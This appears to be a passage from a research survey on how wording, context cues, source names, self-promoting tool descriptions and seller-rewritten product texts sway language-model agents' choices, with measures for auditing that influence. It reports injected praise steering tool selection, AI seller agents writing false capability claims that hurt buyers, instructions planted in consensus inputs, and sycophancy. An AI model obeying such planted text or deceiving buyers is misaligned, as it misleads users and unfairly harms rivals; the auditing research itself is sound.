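Some rewordings don't change which option models prefer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one with a history of behaviour such as smoking or heavy drinking. They asked 12 models, some both with and without reasoning, to choose a patient or "decide randomly". The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models still preferred the random option when the researchers reworded it, for example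 as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance".

Most of the models clearly preferred one option, even though this task has no agreed answer. In their reasoning, they usually acknowledged the second patient's responsibility but rejected it as an unfair basis for the decision. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which models rarely chose to flip a coin, and attribute the difference to their own scenario, where the patients are otherwise identical. A firm preference seems to make a choice less sensitive to small changes of wording, so the lack of an effect here doesn't mean that the same models would resist rewording when they have no strong view.

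### Cues about the situation

A shopping agent also reads why the user wants a product and what kind of page it is on. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested such cues on 12 models with a set of 140,000 trials. Each model chose between a standard and a premium version of the same product, such as two jars of jam. There was no correct answer, because the premium version was better but cost more.

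Each prompt had either no cue, a *hedonic* cue, which presented the purchase as a pleasure, or a *functional* cue, which presented it as a practical task. The researchers used five kinds of cue, which different parties would control in practice. For example, the user decides whether to pay with a gift card or from a bank account, and the retailer decides whether the product appears on a specialist page with staff picks or on a comparison page sorted by price.

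Every model chose the premium version more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Describing the purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary one had the largest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account had the smallest, at 36%. Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to their choices with hedonic cues than with functional ones, so most of the difference came from functional cues making them choose the premium version less often.

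Earlier parts of a conversation can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues put eight other shopping questions before a question that had no cue, without saying what the shopper had chosen in the earlier ones. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight had functional cues and 74% of the time when all eight had hedonic cues. So when an operator runs many choices in one long conversation, the early ones can affect the later ones.

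The cues had the most effect when the model was nearly indifferent without them, which agrees with the results on order. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, but in the Qwen 3 family the two largest models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Reasoning didn't consistently reduce the effect and increased it in two of the four models tested, so the encouraging result from the voting task may not apply to shopping.

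Some of this sensitivity is appropriate. An agent should respond when a user says she is treating herself. But the models also respond when a retailer redesigns its page, and a different choice is harder to defend when the user's needs and both products are the same.

### The name of the source

Platforms often attach a source to each option, such as the newspaper that published a story or the shop that sells a product. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested whether the source alone affects the choice. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products, and controlled for order. Because the content was equivalent, the options in each pair were nearly tied.

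Several models had strong preferences among sources, and larger models generally had stronger ones. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible if the designer wants the source to count, since a specialist's reputation is some evidence of quality, but it is a failure if the designer wants the model to judge only the content.

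Other results are hard to justify on either view. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its handle on the social network X and 51% when it gave the address of its X page. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. Whoever decides how to display a source can therefore change its influence without saying anything false. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest party could go further and imitate the name of a trusted source.

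Asking a model which sources it prefers is not a reliable way to audit its preferences. The rankings that models gave when asked directly often differed from those revealed by their choices between stories or products. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories. The preferences largely remained even when the researchers told models to disregard the source.

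## How far parties have moved the choice by what they write

Stakeholders rarely control the order of the options or the wording of the question, but they write their own reports. To measure how much influence that gives them, researchers change one party's text, keep the options the same, and compare how often a model picks that party's option before and after the change. Most of these experiments concern tools and products, whose sellers already write the descriptions that models read. The tool experiments come closest to a true tie, because a researcher can offer the model two copies of the same tool.

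### One sentence added to a tool's description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, began with test cases in which one tool can fulfil a user's request. They added a second copy of the tool and edited only the copy's description. Because models tend to favour the tool listed first, they presented each pair in both orders, which gave 516 test cases for each edit.

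The most effective single sentence described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and one that "should be called whenever possible". When one of the two descriptions included that sentence, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were 66.9% and 8.5%.

These percentages are what Faghih and colleagues call *correct usage rates*, the share of test cases in which the model calls a tool at least once with the right inputs and never with wrong ones. The two tools' rates can add up to more than 100% because the model may call both correctly in the same case, or to less because it may get the inputs wrong.

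GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 78.9% of cases. The separate rates for the original and the edited copy add up to 88.8%, so it must have used both correctly in 9.9%. It used only the edited copy correctly in 68.4% of cases and only the original in 0.6%, or about three cases. When it used the original correctly, it nearly always used the edited copy correctly as well. Qwen2.5-7B never used both correctly.

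The ratio of the two rates is easier to compare with other experiments. For GPT-4.1 it is about 7.5 to 1, so the edited tool gets 88% of the correct usage. Two tools with identical descriptions would get 50% each, averaged over both orders, so the sentence raised the edited tool's log-odds by about ln 7.5, or 2.0. The same conversion works for the other edits.

| Edit to one description | GPT-4.1, share | GPT-4.1, change in log-odds | Qwen2.5-7B, share | Qwen2.5-7B, change in log-odds |
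|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise plus "should be called whenever possible" | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| Claim that the tool is actively maintained | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| "Developed by Google" | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Longer description | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Usage example | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Professional tone | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
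| Six edits combined | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.4 |

Length and tone, which a designer would usually want the model to ignore, had little effect. A claim about maintenance had a large effect on GPT-4.1, and it is less clear whether the model should ignore that. A designer might well want the claim to count if it were true, but the researchers had added it to one of two otherwise identical tools, and the model had no way to check it.

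The edits had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The combined description contained the strong praise, the maintenance claim, the longer text, the user count, the example and the phrase "Trusted by OpenAI". For GPT-4.1, the separate effects of these six edits add up to about 4.4 in log-odds, but their combined effect was 2.5. The strong sentence shows the same pattern. Its praise alone gave a ratio of 4.4 to 1 and its instruction alone gave 3.0 to 1, but together they gave 7.5 to 1, less than the 13 to 1 obtained by multiplying the two ratios.

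The user lost nothing in this experiment, because both tools did the same job. GPT-4.1 completed about 79% of the requests correctly with the strong sentence and 81% when the two descriptions were identical. Only the developer of the unedited tool lost out, so an auditor who measured only how well the system served users would have missed the effect.

### Newer models that must pick one tool

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and required each to call exactly one of two tools, which prevented double use. To separate praise from information, Wang gave both tools the same functional description, evened out their length with neutral filler, and used a script to check that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

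The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts, and promises of happy users. Together, all four raised the praised tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. That multiplies the odds by about 23 and 10, or adds about 3.1 and 2.3 to the log-odds. Used alone, superlatives such as "world-class" had the largest effect, adding 31 points with nano and 39 with mini. Promises of happy users added only 6 and 4 points.

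Each share is the proportion of prompts on which the model picked the praised tool. Both models ran at a temperature of 0 and made one pick per prompt, so the shares don't show how likely a model was to pick that tool on any one prompt. An average over prompts can also hide large differences between them. For nano, praise multiplied the odds of picking the praised tool by about 5 when that tool came first and by about 130 when it came second.

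Adding a checkable specification, such as a weather tool's grid resolution of 9 km, raised nano's picks by 28 points. Adding a superlative raised them by 31 points, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. A developer who spends months improving a forecast could therefore gain no more from describing the improvement than a rival gains from writing "world-class".

Wang also tested tools that weren't equally suitable. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the region or language the user needed, but it did lead them to choose tools with a numerical limit too low for the request. With praise, nano's rate of choosing such tools rose from 16% to 51% of trials, and mini's rose from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, a request involving a 300 MB file, nano chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit 80% of the time, though it did so half the time without praise.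 This matters for an approved list because an approved tool rarely suits every request.

Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main data, then ran the experiment once on three kinds of tool that Wang had not used to develop the analysis. On these tools, the full set of praise added 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. The results cover only these two small models, and they remain provisional until two independent raters have checked whether any of the praise phrases makes a factual claim.

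An earlier, exploratory set of trials by Wang suggests that the direction of the effect varies less between models than its size. All five models preferred a sales-heavy description to a neutral one, from 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. But the sales-heavy texts were also longer and contained words such as "fastest", so the preference can't be attributed to praise alone.

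Descriptions can matter even without sales language. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among tools with similar functions, found that swapping descriptions between tools produced an average probability shift of 0.34 in Gemini's picks. By the ceiling tanh(D/4), a shift that large requires a D of at least 1.4. The best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request in meaning. A designer would partly want this, but it also means that a developer can get a tool chosen more often by echoing the words users are likely to type.

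### A seller rewrites one product's description

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows a buying agent eight products on one page. They used real listings for eight types of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent's only requirement was to find a good product for a typical person.

For each type of product, the researchers ran 200 trials with the products in shuffled positions and recorded how often the agent bought each one. They chose one product at random from those with at least one sale. A second model, acting for that product's seller, received the page, the product's features and the sales of every product, and suggested a new description. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the trials with the same 200 arrangements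 and the new description, so any difference in sales had to come from the text or from chance.

| Buying agent | Average change in market share | Statistically significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

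In the other 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buying agent, the change wasn't statistically significant. If each average gives the eight product types equal weight, nearly all of the gain comes from the six significant cases. The remaining combinations average between about −0.5 and +1.2 points. Almost no seller therefore gained close to the average of 5 points, since most gained little or nothing and a few gained a lot.

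The 18 may include real gains that were too small to detect. With 200 trials before and 200 after, a product that starts with a 20% share has to gain about 8 percentage points before the change can be distinguished from chance.

The gains also depended on which agent was shopping, so a seller who tunes a description for one agent can't count on the same result from another. Only the phone cover gained significantly with two of the three agents, and no product did with all three.

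These choices only loosely resemble a tie. The shopper stated no requirements, so no product was correct and all eight were acceptable. But the products differed in price, rating and brand, and the agents didn't treat them as equals. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two agents bought it about 25% of the time. Some staplers never sold. A product far behind the leader would need a large change in log-odds before its share moved much, which may explain why so many rewrites had no visible effect.

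We can still put a lower limit on the effect of the strongest rewrite. A change of d in log-odds can move a share by at most tanh(d/4), so a gain of 23.6 points requires an increase of at least 0.96 in log-odds, whatever the starting share. For comparison, Allouah and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 stars in a product's average rating would raise a 10% share to between 15% and 20%, depending on the agent, which is an increase of about 0.5 to 0.8 in log-odds. The strongest rewrite therefore had a larger effect than a slightly better customer rating, without inventing any features.

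The size of these effects is hard to compare with the results for tools because the shopping agent had prices, ratings and pictures to go on as well as the description, and the seller's model had to avoid making things up. In the tool experiments, the model had little to go on except the text, which could contain any claim.

### When every party edits

The advantage a party gains by editing should shrink once its rivals edit too. Faghih and colleagues tested this by editing two copies of a tool in different ways and averaging the results over ten models. The strong praise is the sentence that worked best on GPT-4.1.

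| One tool's description | The rival's description | First tool's share | Advantage in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | Original | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| Strong praise | "Trusted by OpenAI" | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Strong praise | Longer text | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Strong praise | Claim of active maintenance | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Strong praise | Usage example | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Strong praise | All six edits combined | 0.49 | 0.0 |

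A rival tool with a weaker edit recovers about a quarter to two fifths of the advantage in log-odds but is still used much less. The gap closes only when the rival's text also includes the strong praise, as the combined description does. Faghih and colleagues didn't test the same edit against itself, but two tools with identical descriptions must each get half the usage when averaged over both orders. The wording then gives neither tool an advantage, and the choice depends on their order in the list.

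Combining more edits doesn't always increase usage. Averaged over the ten models, the combined description took 0.75 of the usage from an unedited rival, while the strong praise alone took 0.92. When the two competed directly, GPT-4.1 chose the combined description about twice as often, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, chose the praise alone by 48% to 37%. Because the models differ, a developer who wants the best result has to test its text on the model that will read it.

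Wang explains with a small model from game theory why developers would keep editing even though their efforts cancel out. Suppose two equal tools compete and praise multiplies the odds of being picked by κ. A tool that praises itself while its rival doesn't gets a share of κ/(κ + 1) instead of 1/2. If the rival already praises itself, joining in raises the tool's share from 1/(κ + 1) to 1/2. The gain is the same in both cases, and as a proportion of the fair share of 1/2 it comes to

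(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

This fraction is 0.92 for nano (κ = 23) and 0.82 for mini (κ = 10). Whatever the rival does, adding praise is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than that fraction of the value of the traffic a tool would get in an even split. If both developers add it, each gets half the traffic, as before, but has paid for the text, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. This result is calculated from measured odds, not observed in an experiment with competing developers.

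In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with ten real data-retrieval tools and 360 questions for each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. Before the competition, they ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each question. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, then chose among the tools. For each question, an agent saw only the ten descriptions, in a new random order, and called one tool.

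Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description each round. It had access to what its tool returned, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The agent's only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round. The prompt didn't encourage exaggeration or include an instruction to be honest. The researchers repeated the competition with five models as the sellers.

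With all five models, the descriptions claimed more and more kinds of data, including kinds that the tools failed to return for most targets. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool ended up with a share at least ten points lower than under the developers' original descriptions.

The harm to buyers depended on which model acted as the seller. With four of the five models, false claims stayed rare, and buyers who moved away from the best tool chose other capable tools, so they still got their answers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims each that contradicted the output the seller had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. These sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions and chose by position in the list. Buyers'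 success rate fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where picking at random would have given 28%.

The tools in this market varied widely in quality. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none. In an approved set of equally good tools, the same competition wouldn't have hurt the buyers, but it could still have decided which developers got the business. The results also limit how far Wang's calculation applies. Its prediction of equal shares is reasonable when all the texts become alike, but when sellers edit differently, whoever edits best can gain a lasting advantage.

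Competition can also reduce everyone's share if the model is free to choose nothing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, describes earlier work on search assistants in which all products were recommended less often as more sellers manipulated their pages. If a model has to pick one option from a permitted set, the options can't all be chosen less often.

### Opinions submitted for a group's decision

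For the cooperative, the most useful experiment would keep the members' ballots and opinions the same, rewrite one member's text to be longer, more polished or more insistent, and measure the change in the model's pick. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest research concerns models that draft a text for a group, summarise its opinions or argue with one person.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a well-known drafting system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts 16 statements meant to capture their common ground, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predictions. The system does this four times, then the members themselves rank the four winners and the voting rule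 picks one.

A member's wording could affect both the drafts and the predicted rankings. But people make the final ranking, so they can reject a statement that favours the best writer if at least one of the four statements doesn't. The Habermas Machine therefore offers more protection against this influence than the cooperative, where the model makes the final choice.

Its developers checked whose opinions reached the winning statement. They represented each text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then estimated how much weight each member's opinion had in the winner. According to Chooi and colleagues, minority members' opinions had a non-negligible weight on average. This result concerns what members believed rather than how they wrote, but researchers could use the same method to find out whether long or polished opinions get more weight.

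Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that asking a model for a fair statement gives the model control over the agenda, because nobody can see which parts of the opinions it chose to emphasise. They propose building the statement token by token instead. A language model prompted with a member's opinion scores each possible token on that member's behalf, and one version of their method searches for the statement that does best for the least satisfied member.

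That makes the drafting more transparent, but the scores still come from a model's reading of the members' texts. The method could even reward overstatement. If a member writes so uncompromisingly that her stand-in gives every compromise a low score, she becomes the least satisfied member, and the search then favors statements that raise her score. An evaluator has the same incentive to enter 0 when a developer averages ratings. Blair and Larson measure how well their statements match the members' views but don't test whether members could exploit the method.

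A sequel to *Generative Social Choice* offers some protection against people gaining influence by writing more. It gives each group of like-minded people a share of the final document in proportion to their number, so ten people who agree get the same space whether they write ten sentences or ten pages. But a model still uses what each person wrote to estimate how much they would like a statement. The experiments, on drug reviews and comments from an online deliberation, compare how well different methods represent the participants. They don't test whether rewriting someone's opinion would change the result.

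Research on summaries gives more reason to suspect that style matters, but it doesn't test this directly either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that a city council's summaries of public comments could favour people with more formal education, because models learn to summarise from news articles and government reports. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models' summaries of European Parliament debates covered some groups better than others. Claude models in particular covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more completely. But these speakers differ from their opponents in what they say as well as how they say it, so wording may not explain the difference in coverage.

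*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions to test how faithfully models summarise them, including minority views. Researchers could use a collection like this for the missing experiment, by rewriting a few of the opinions in a different style and seeing whether the summary changes.

The best evidence on insistence comes from conversations between a model and one person. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pushing more than once added little. Of the 2,453 cases in which a model ended up adopting the user's answer, 84% began right after the first push, 9% after the second and 7% after the third. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that reasoning step by step, the strategy people used most often, changed the model's response 41% of the time. In both studies the model received arguments from only one side, whereas a member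 of the cooperative has six neighbours whose texts may answer hers.

Insistence may work differently in a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) mixed people with AI agents over several rounds and varied how readily the agents adopted other participants' expressions. Agents that kept their own expressions had much more influence on the content of the consensus, but their groups reached weaker agreement. The insistent parties in that study were models and part of the audience was human, the reverse of the cooperative's situation.

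*Position Matters More Than Channel* used assertive and hedged notes, which are closer to the cooperative's arrangement. But its questions had correct answers, so its results are about errors rather than choices among acceptable options.

A participant can also submit text that contains instructions for the model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) found that models writing consensus statements were especially vulnerable to this when opinions were closely divided.

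Without a direct test, the results for tools give only a rough idea of what might happen in the cooperative. The fictional member's new reason added 0.9 to the library's log-odds, more than a longer description added with GPT-4.1 and less than a claim of active maintenance did. If her text had added 2 to the log-odds, as the strongest sentence of praise did, the library's probability would have risen from 0.35 to 0.80. But the two tools in the tool experiment were identical except for the added sentence, while the cooperative's model has three different uses and seven sets of reasons to consider. The effect could be much smaller in the cooperative, or larger if one member writes far more persuasively than the rest.

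## Choose the quantity that measures how much probability a party can move

Experiments on wording measure its effect in flip rates, percentage points or log-odds. The same rewrite can have an effect that looks large in one unit and negligible in another, so an auditor should choose a measure before running any tests, based on the question they need to answer.

After the cooperative's member rewrote her reason, the probability of the workshop fell from 0.40 to 0.26, that of the library rose from 0.35 to 0.57, and that of the garden room fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The table gives the value of each measure for that change.

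| Measure | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability shift | How much of the choice moved, in any direction? | 0.22 |
| Gain for a named option | How much more likely did the party's favourite become? | 0.22 |
| Change in log-odds | How hard did the text push, wherever the option started? | 0.90 |
| Gain in expected utility | What is the change worth to the party? | 0.18 |
| Flip | Did the most probable option change? | Yes |

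### Probability shift and gain

To see what a probability shift of 0.22 means, suppose the model makes the choice 100 times with each version of her reason, and its picks match the probabilities exactly. If the auditor pairs each run from one set with a run from the other, the picks will differ in at least 22 pairs, no matter how the runs are paired. The total probability of any group of options rises or falls by at most 0.22.

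The gain for option x is q(x) − p(x), where p is the distribution before the change and q is the distribution after it. The gain can't exceed the probability shift, but it can be much smaller. If the member's text had moved 0.10 of probability from the workshop to the garden room, the shift would have been 0.10 and the library's gain would have been zero. An auditor can use the gain when they know which option a party wants, and the shift when they don't know or also care about side effects.

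In their voting experiment, Wang and Zhang use the gain, a rise of 64.5 percentage points in the share of runs choosing B. Their counts give a slightly larger probability shift, 0.687, because the share of unusable replies also rose.

Both figures come from answers pooled over 82 models, and pooling can hide movement. If a text moves one model 20 points towards an option and another model 20 points away, the pooled shift is zero. An auditor should calculate the shift for each model and each question before averaging.

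### Change in log-odds

The same shift in log-odds changes an option's probability less when that probability starts near 0 or 1, so the change in log-odds is the better measure for comparing texts that had different starting probabilities. This works only if a text shifts the log-odds by roughly the same amount whatever the starting probability, and there is some evidence that it does.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They define the *gap* as the log-odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one, and the *push* as how much the sentence reduces that gap. In the cooperative, the workshop's gap over the library was ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. Afterwards it was ln(0.26/0.57), or −0.79, so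 the push was 0.92. This is slightly more than 0.90 because it compares the library with the workshop alone.

On questions that a model answered correctly by itself, the push from a wrong suggestion varied by at most a factor of two or three between the least and most certain answers, while the gap grew several-fold. Log-odds are therefore a reasonable but inexact common scale. These results come from the first token of the answer, so they may not hold for models that reason before answering.

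An auditor who reports a change in log-odds should also give the starting probability, because the change alone doesn't show how many decisions the text would alter.

### Gain in expected utility

Suppose the member values the library at 1, the garden room at 0.5 and the workshop at 0. Her expected utility rises from 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475 to 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.655, a gain of 0.18. When the workshop was her second choice, the gain was 0.15. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so this measure depends on the party's preferences as well as the text.

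The gain can never exceed the probability shift multiplied by the spread of her utilities:

Σ u(x) [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ shift × (highest u − lowest u).

The limit holds because each unit of probability that moves from one option to another can gain her at most the difference in value between her best and worst permitted options. Here 0.14 moved from the workshop to the library, a gain of 1 per unit for her, and 0.08 moved from the garden room to the library, a gain of 0.5 per unit. Her total gain is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18, below the limit of 0.22. A member who valued only the library would gain the full 0.22.

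The spread covers only the permitted set, so it doesn't matter how much she would hate a gym. The same limit applies to losses. An auditor who keeps the probability shift small therefore limits what any member can gain or lose from the rewording, without asking anyone about their preferences.

### Flip rate

Flip rates are easy to explain, and an auditor can calculate them without access to probabilities. But they miss changes that don't alter the top option, so they can make a real effect look negligible. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase. The model usually favoured one profession so strongly that this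 bias didn't change its answer.

Flip rates can also rank models misleadingly. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of models that allocate medical care between two people, measured how far extra information moved them towards the second person. When the information concerned caregiving, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average probability shift in the study but a flip rate of 0.19, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. In some cases, DeepSeek had initially given the second person a probability so far below one half that even a large shift didn't change its answer.

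Yao and colleagues found something similar when they compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by 2 to 20. The assistants therefore flipped less often when a single prompt contained a wrong suggestion, although the suggestion influenced them about as strongly. Someone who picks a model for its low flip rate might just be getting one with large typical leads, which is little protection when the approved options are nearly tied.

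The flip rate and the average probability shift sometimes agree. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies compressed decision models rather than changed prompts, found a median ratio of 0.92 between them on familiar kinds of task when compression rounded the model's weights. But the shift predicted flips poorly when compression deleted parts of the model.

A case with two options shows why the ratio can be close to 1. Suppose an option's starting probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 across many questions, and a text adds 0.05 to each. The top option changes only where the option started between 0.45 and 0.50, which is 5% of the questions. The same shift changes the top option more often when many questions are near-ties and less often when most have a clear favourite.

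An auditor also has to define a flip carefully if the model samples. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) warns that flip rates depend on the decoding method and on how a program extracts the answer. In the cooperative, a single pick made before the rewriting would differ from one made after it 65.4% of the time, but two picks made with the *same* reason would differ 65.5% of the time. Comparing single picks therefore reveals nothing about the rewriting, so the auditor has to compare the most probable option in each context.

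### Other published measures

Some measures combine the effect of the wording with uncertainty that was already there. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) averages a model's answers over 30 wordings of the same instruction. Its *sensitivity* is the entropy of that average, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, scaled from 0 to 1. Averaging the cooperative's two distributions gives a sensitivity of 0.96. If the member had never changed her reason, it would have been 0.98, because the three uses have similar probabilities.

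Errica and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where the same prompt nearly always gives the same answer, so this problem hardly affects their results. They also used total variation distance, but to compare different inputs from the same category rather than different wordings.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. For the cooperative it is about 0.025, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. That number is hard to translate into decisions. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, however, it detected moderate effects far more reliably than the flip rate did. The probability shift also uses the probabilities directly, so it should share much of that advantage, although their simulations didn't test it.

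Flemings and colleagues define *context influence* as the absolute change in an output's log probability when a text is removed. Suppose deleting the member's rewritten reason would restore the original probabilities. If the model picks the library, the reason's context influence is |ln(0.57/0.35)|, or 0.49. If it picks the workshop, the influence is 0.43, even though the reason made the workshop less likely.

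Ignoring the direction suits Flemings and colleagues' purpose of estimating how much an output reveals about private text in the prompt, but an auditor who wants to know whom the text helped needs the direction. For longer outputs, they add up the absolute changes token by token, so a text that makes "garden" more likely and "room" less likely can have a large influence without changing the garden room's probability. Removing a text also removes its facts, so context influence measures the effect of everything she wrote, not just her phrasing.

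The *steerability index* does have a direction. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, put k statements that express a trait, such as agreeableness, into a model's instructions and then asked it yes-or-no questions about that trait. Let B be the distance from the model's original behaviour to the most extreme behaviour possible in the intended direction, A the same distance after steering, and M the distance between the two extremes. The index is

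(B − A) / M.

For the library, the extremes are probabilities of 1 and 0, so the index is (0.65 − 0.43)/1 = 0.22, the same as the gain. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to a model's capacity for steering, but the formula divides by the full range instead of the remaining room to move. An option that starts at a probability of 0.95 can therefore never score above 0.05. Dividing by the remaining room would give the library 0.22/0.65, or 0.34.

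With one statement, Llama-3-8B's average index was 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. Granite-7B's was 0.05 towards them and 0.16 away. An auditor should therefore test whether texts against an option have more effect than texts for it. Miehling and colleagues also plot the index against the number of statements, which shows how much effort each gain takes. More statements usually had more effect.

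### An average rewrite and the best one found

Each of these measures also depends on which rewrites the auditor tries. Suppose ten rewrites of the member's reason change the library's probability by −3, −2, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 22 percentage points. An auditor who tried a single ordinary rewrite might see no effect. The average change is 3.2 points, or 4.2 if direction is ignored, and the largest is 22.

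The average absolute change in probability estimates how much the choice depends on incidental differences in phrasing. The largest gain is more relevant to manipulation, because a member who can test ten drafts will submit the one that gains 22 points. The average signed change is useful for checking whether a particular style helps, but gains and losses can cancel out.

Ordinary rewrites also provide a baseline. Yang and colleagues found that switching the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. In another test, the share of answers that changed on one type of question rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases changed more of the text, so a fair baseline has to change about as many words as the edit being tested. When they re-examined an audit of demographic bias with raw effects of up to 1.0 in log-odds, none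 of the differences clearly exceeded the effect of a comparable paraphrase. The library's 0.90 could therefore reflect ordinary sensitivity to rewording rather than a specially persuasive text.

Naming an option can also push a model toward it. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, stating that B was one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that B was the answer. An auditor could therefore compare the effect of a member's reason with that of a neutral sentence that names her favourite use.

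The largest effect found is a lower bound on what is possible, because a text with a larger effect may exist among those the auditor didn't try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody can test them all. The result means little unless the auditor also reports how many drafts they tried, how long the drafts could be, whether the search used the model's probabilities or only its picks, and whether the texts had to be true and readable.

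Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, can express such limits. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) calls an output *reachable* if some prompt makes the model produce it. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a set of examples if, in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens reaches the target output. For an approved list, the equivalent would be the share of decisions in which a stakeholder with k words can make her option the most probable one.

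"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make three open models continue a passage with a chosen token. The search found a prompt that produced the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. But the search allowed meaningless strings, which the cooperative's members would notice, so these figures don't show how much a readable paragraph could change the probabilities.

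Random sampling can give a guarantee about common outcomes, but not against a party that searches for rare ones. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) calculate how many random inputs an auditor needs to see every outcome above a chosen frequency. With three permitted uses, 80 random texts give 95% confidence of seeing every use that comes up at least 5% of the time. A use that only one text in 1,000 produces would probably not appear, but a member could search for that text. The guarantee also holds only for the kind of texts the auditor sampled.

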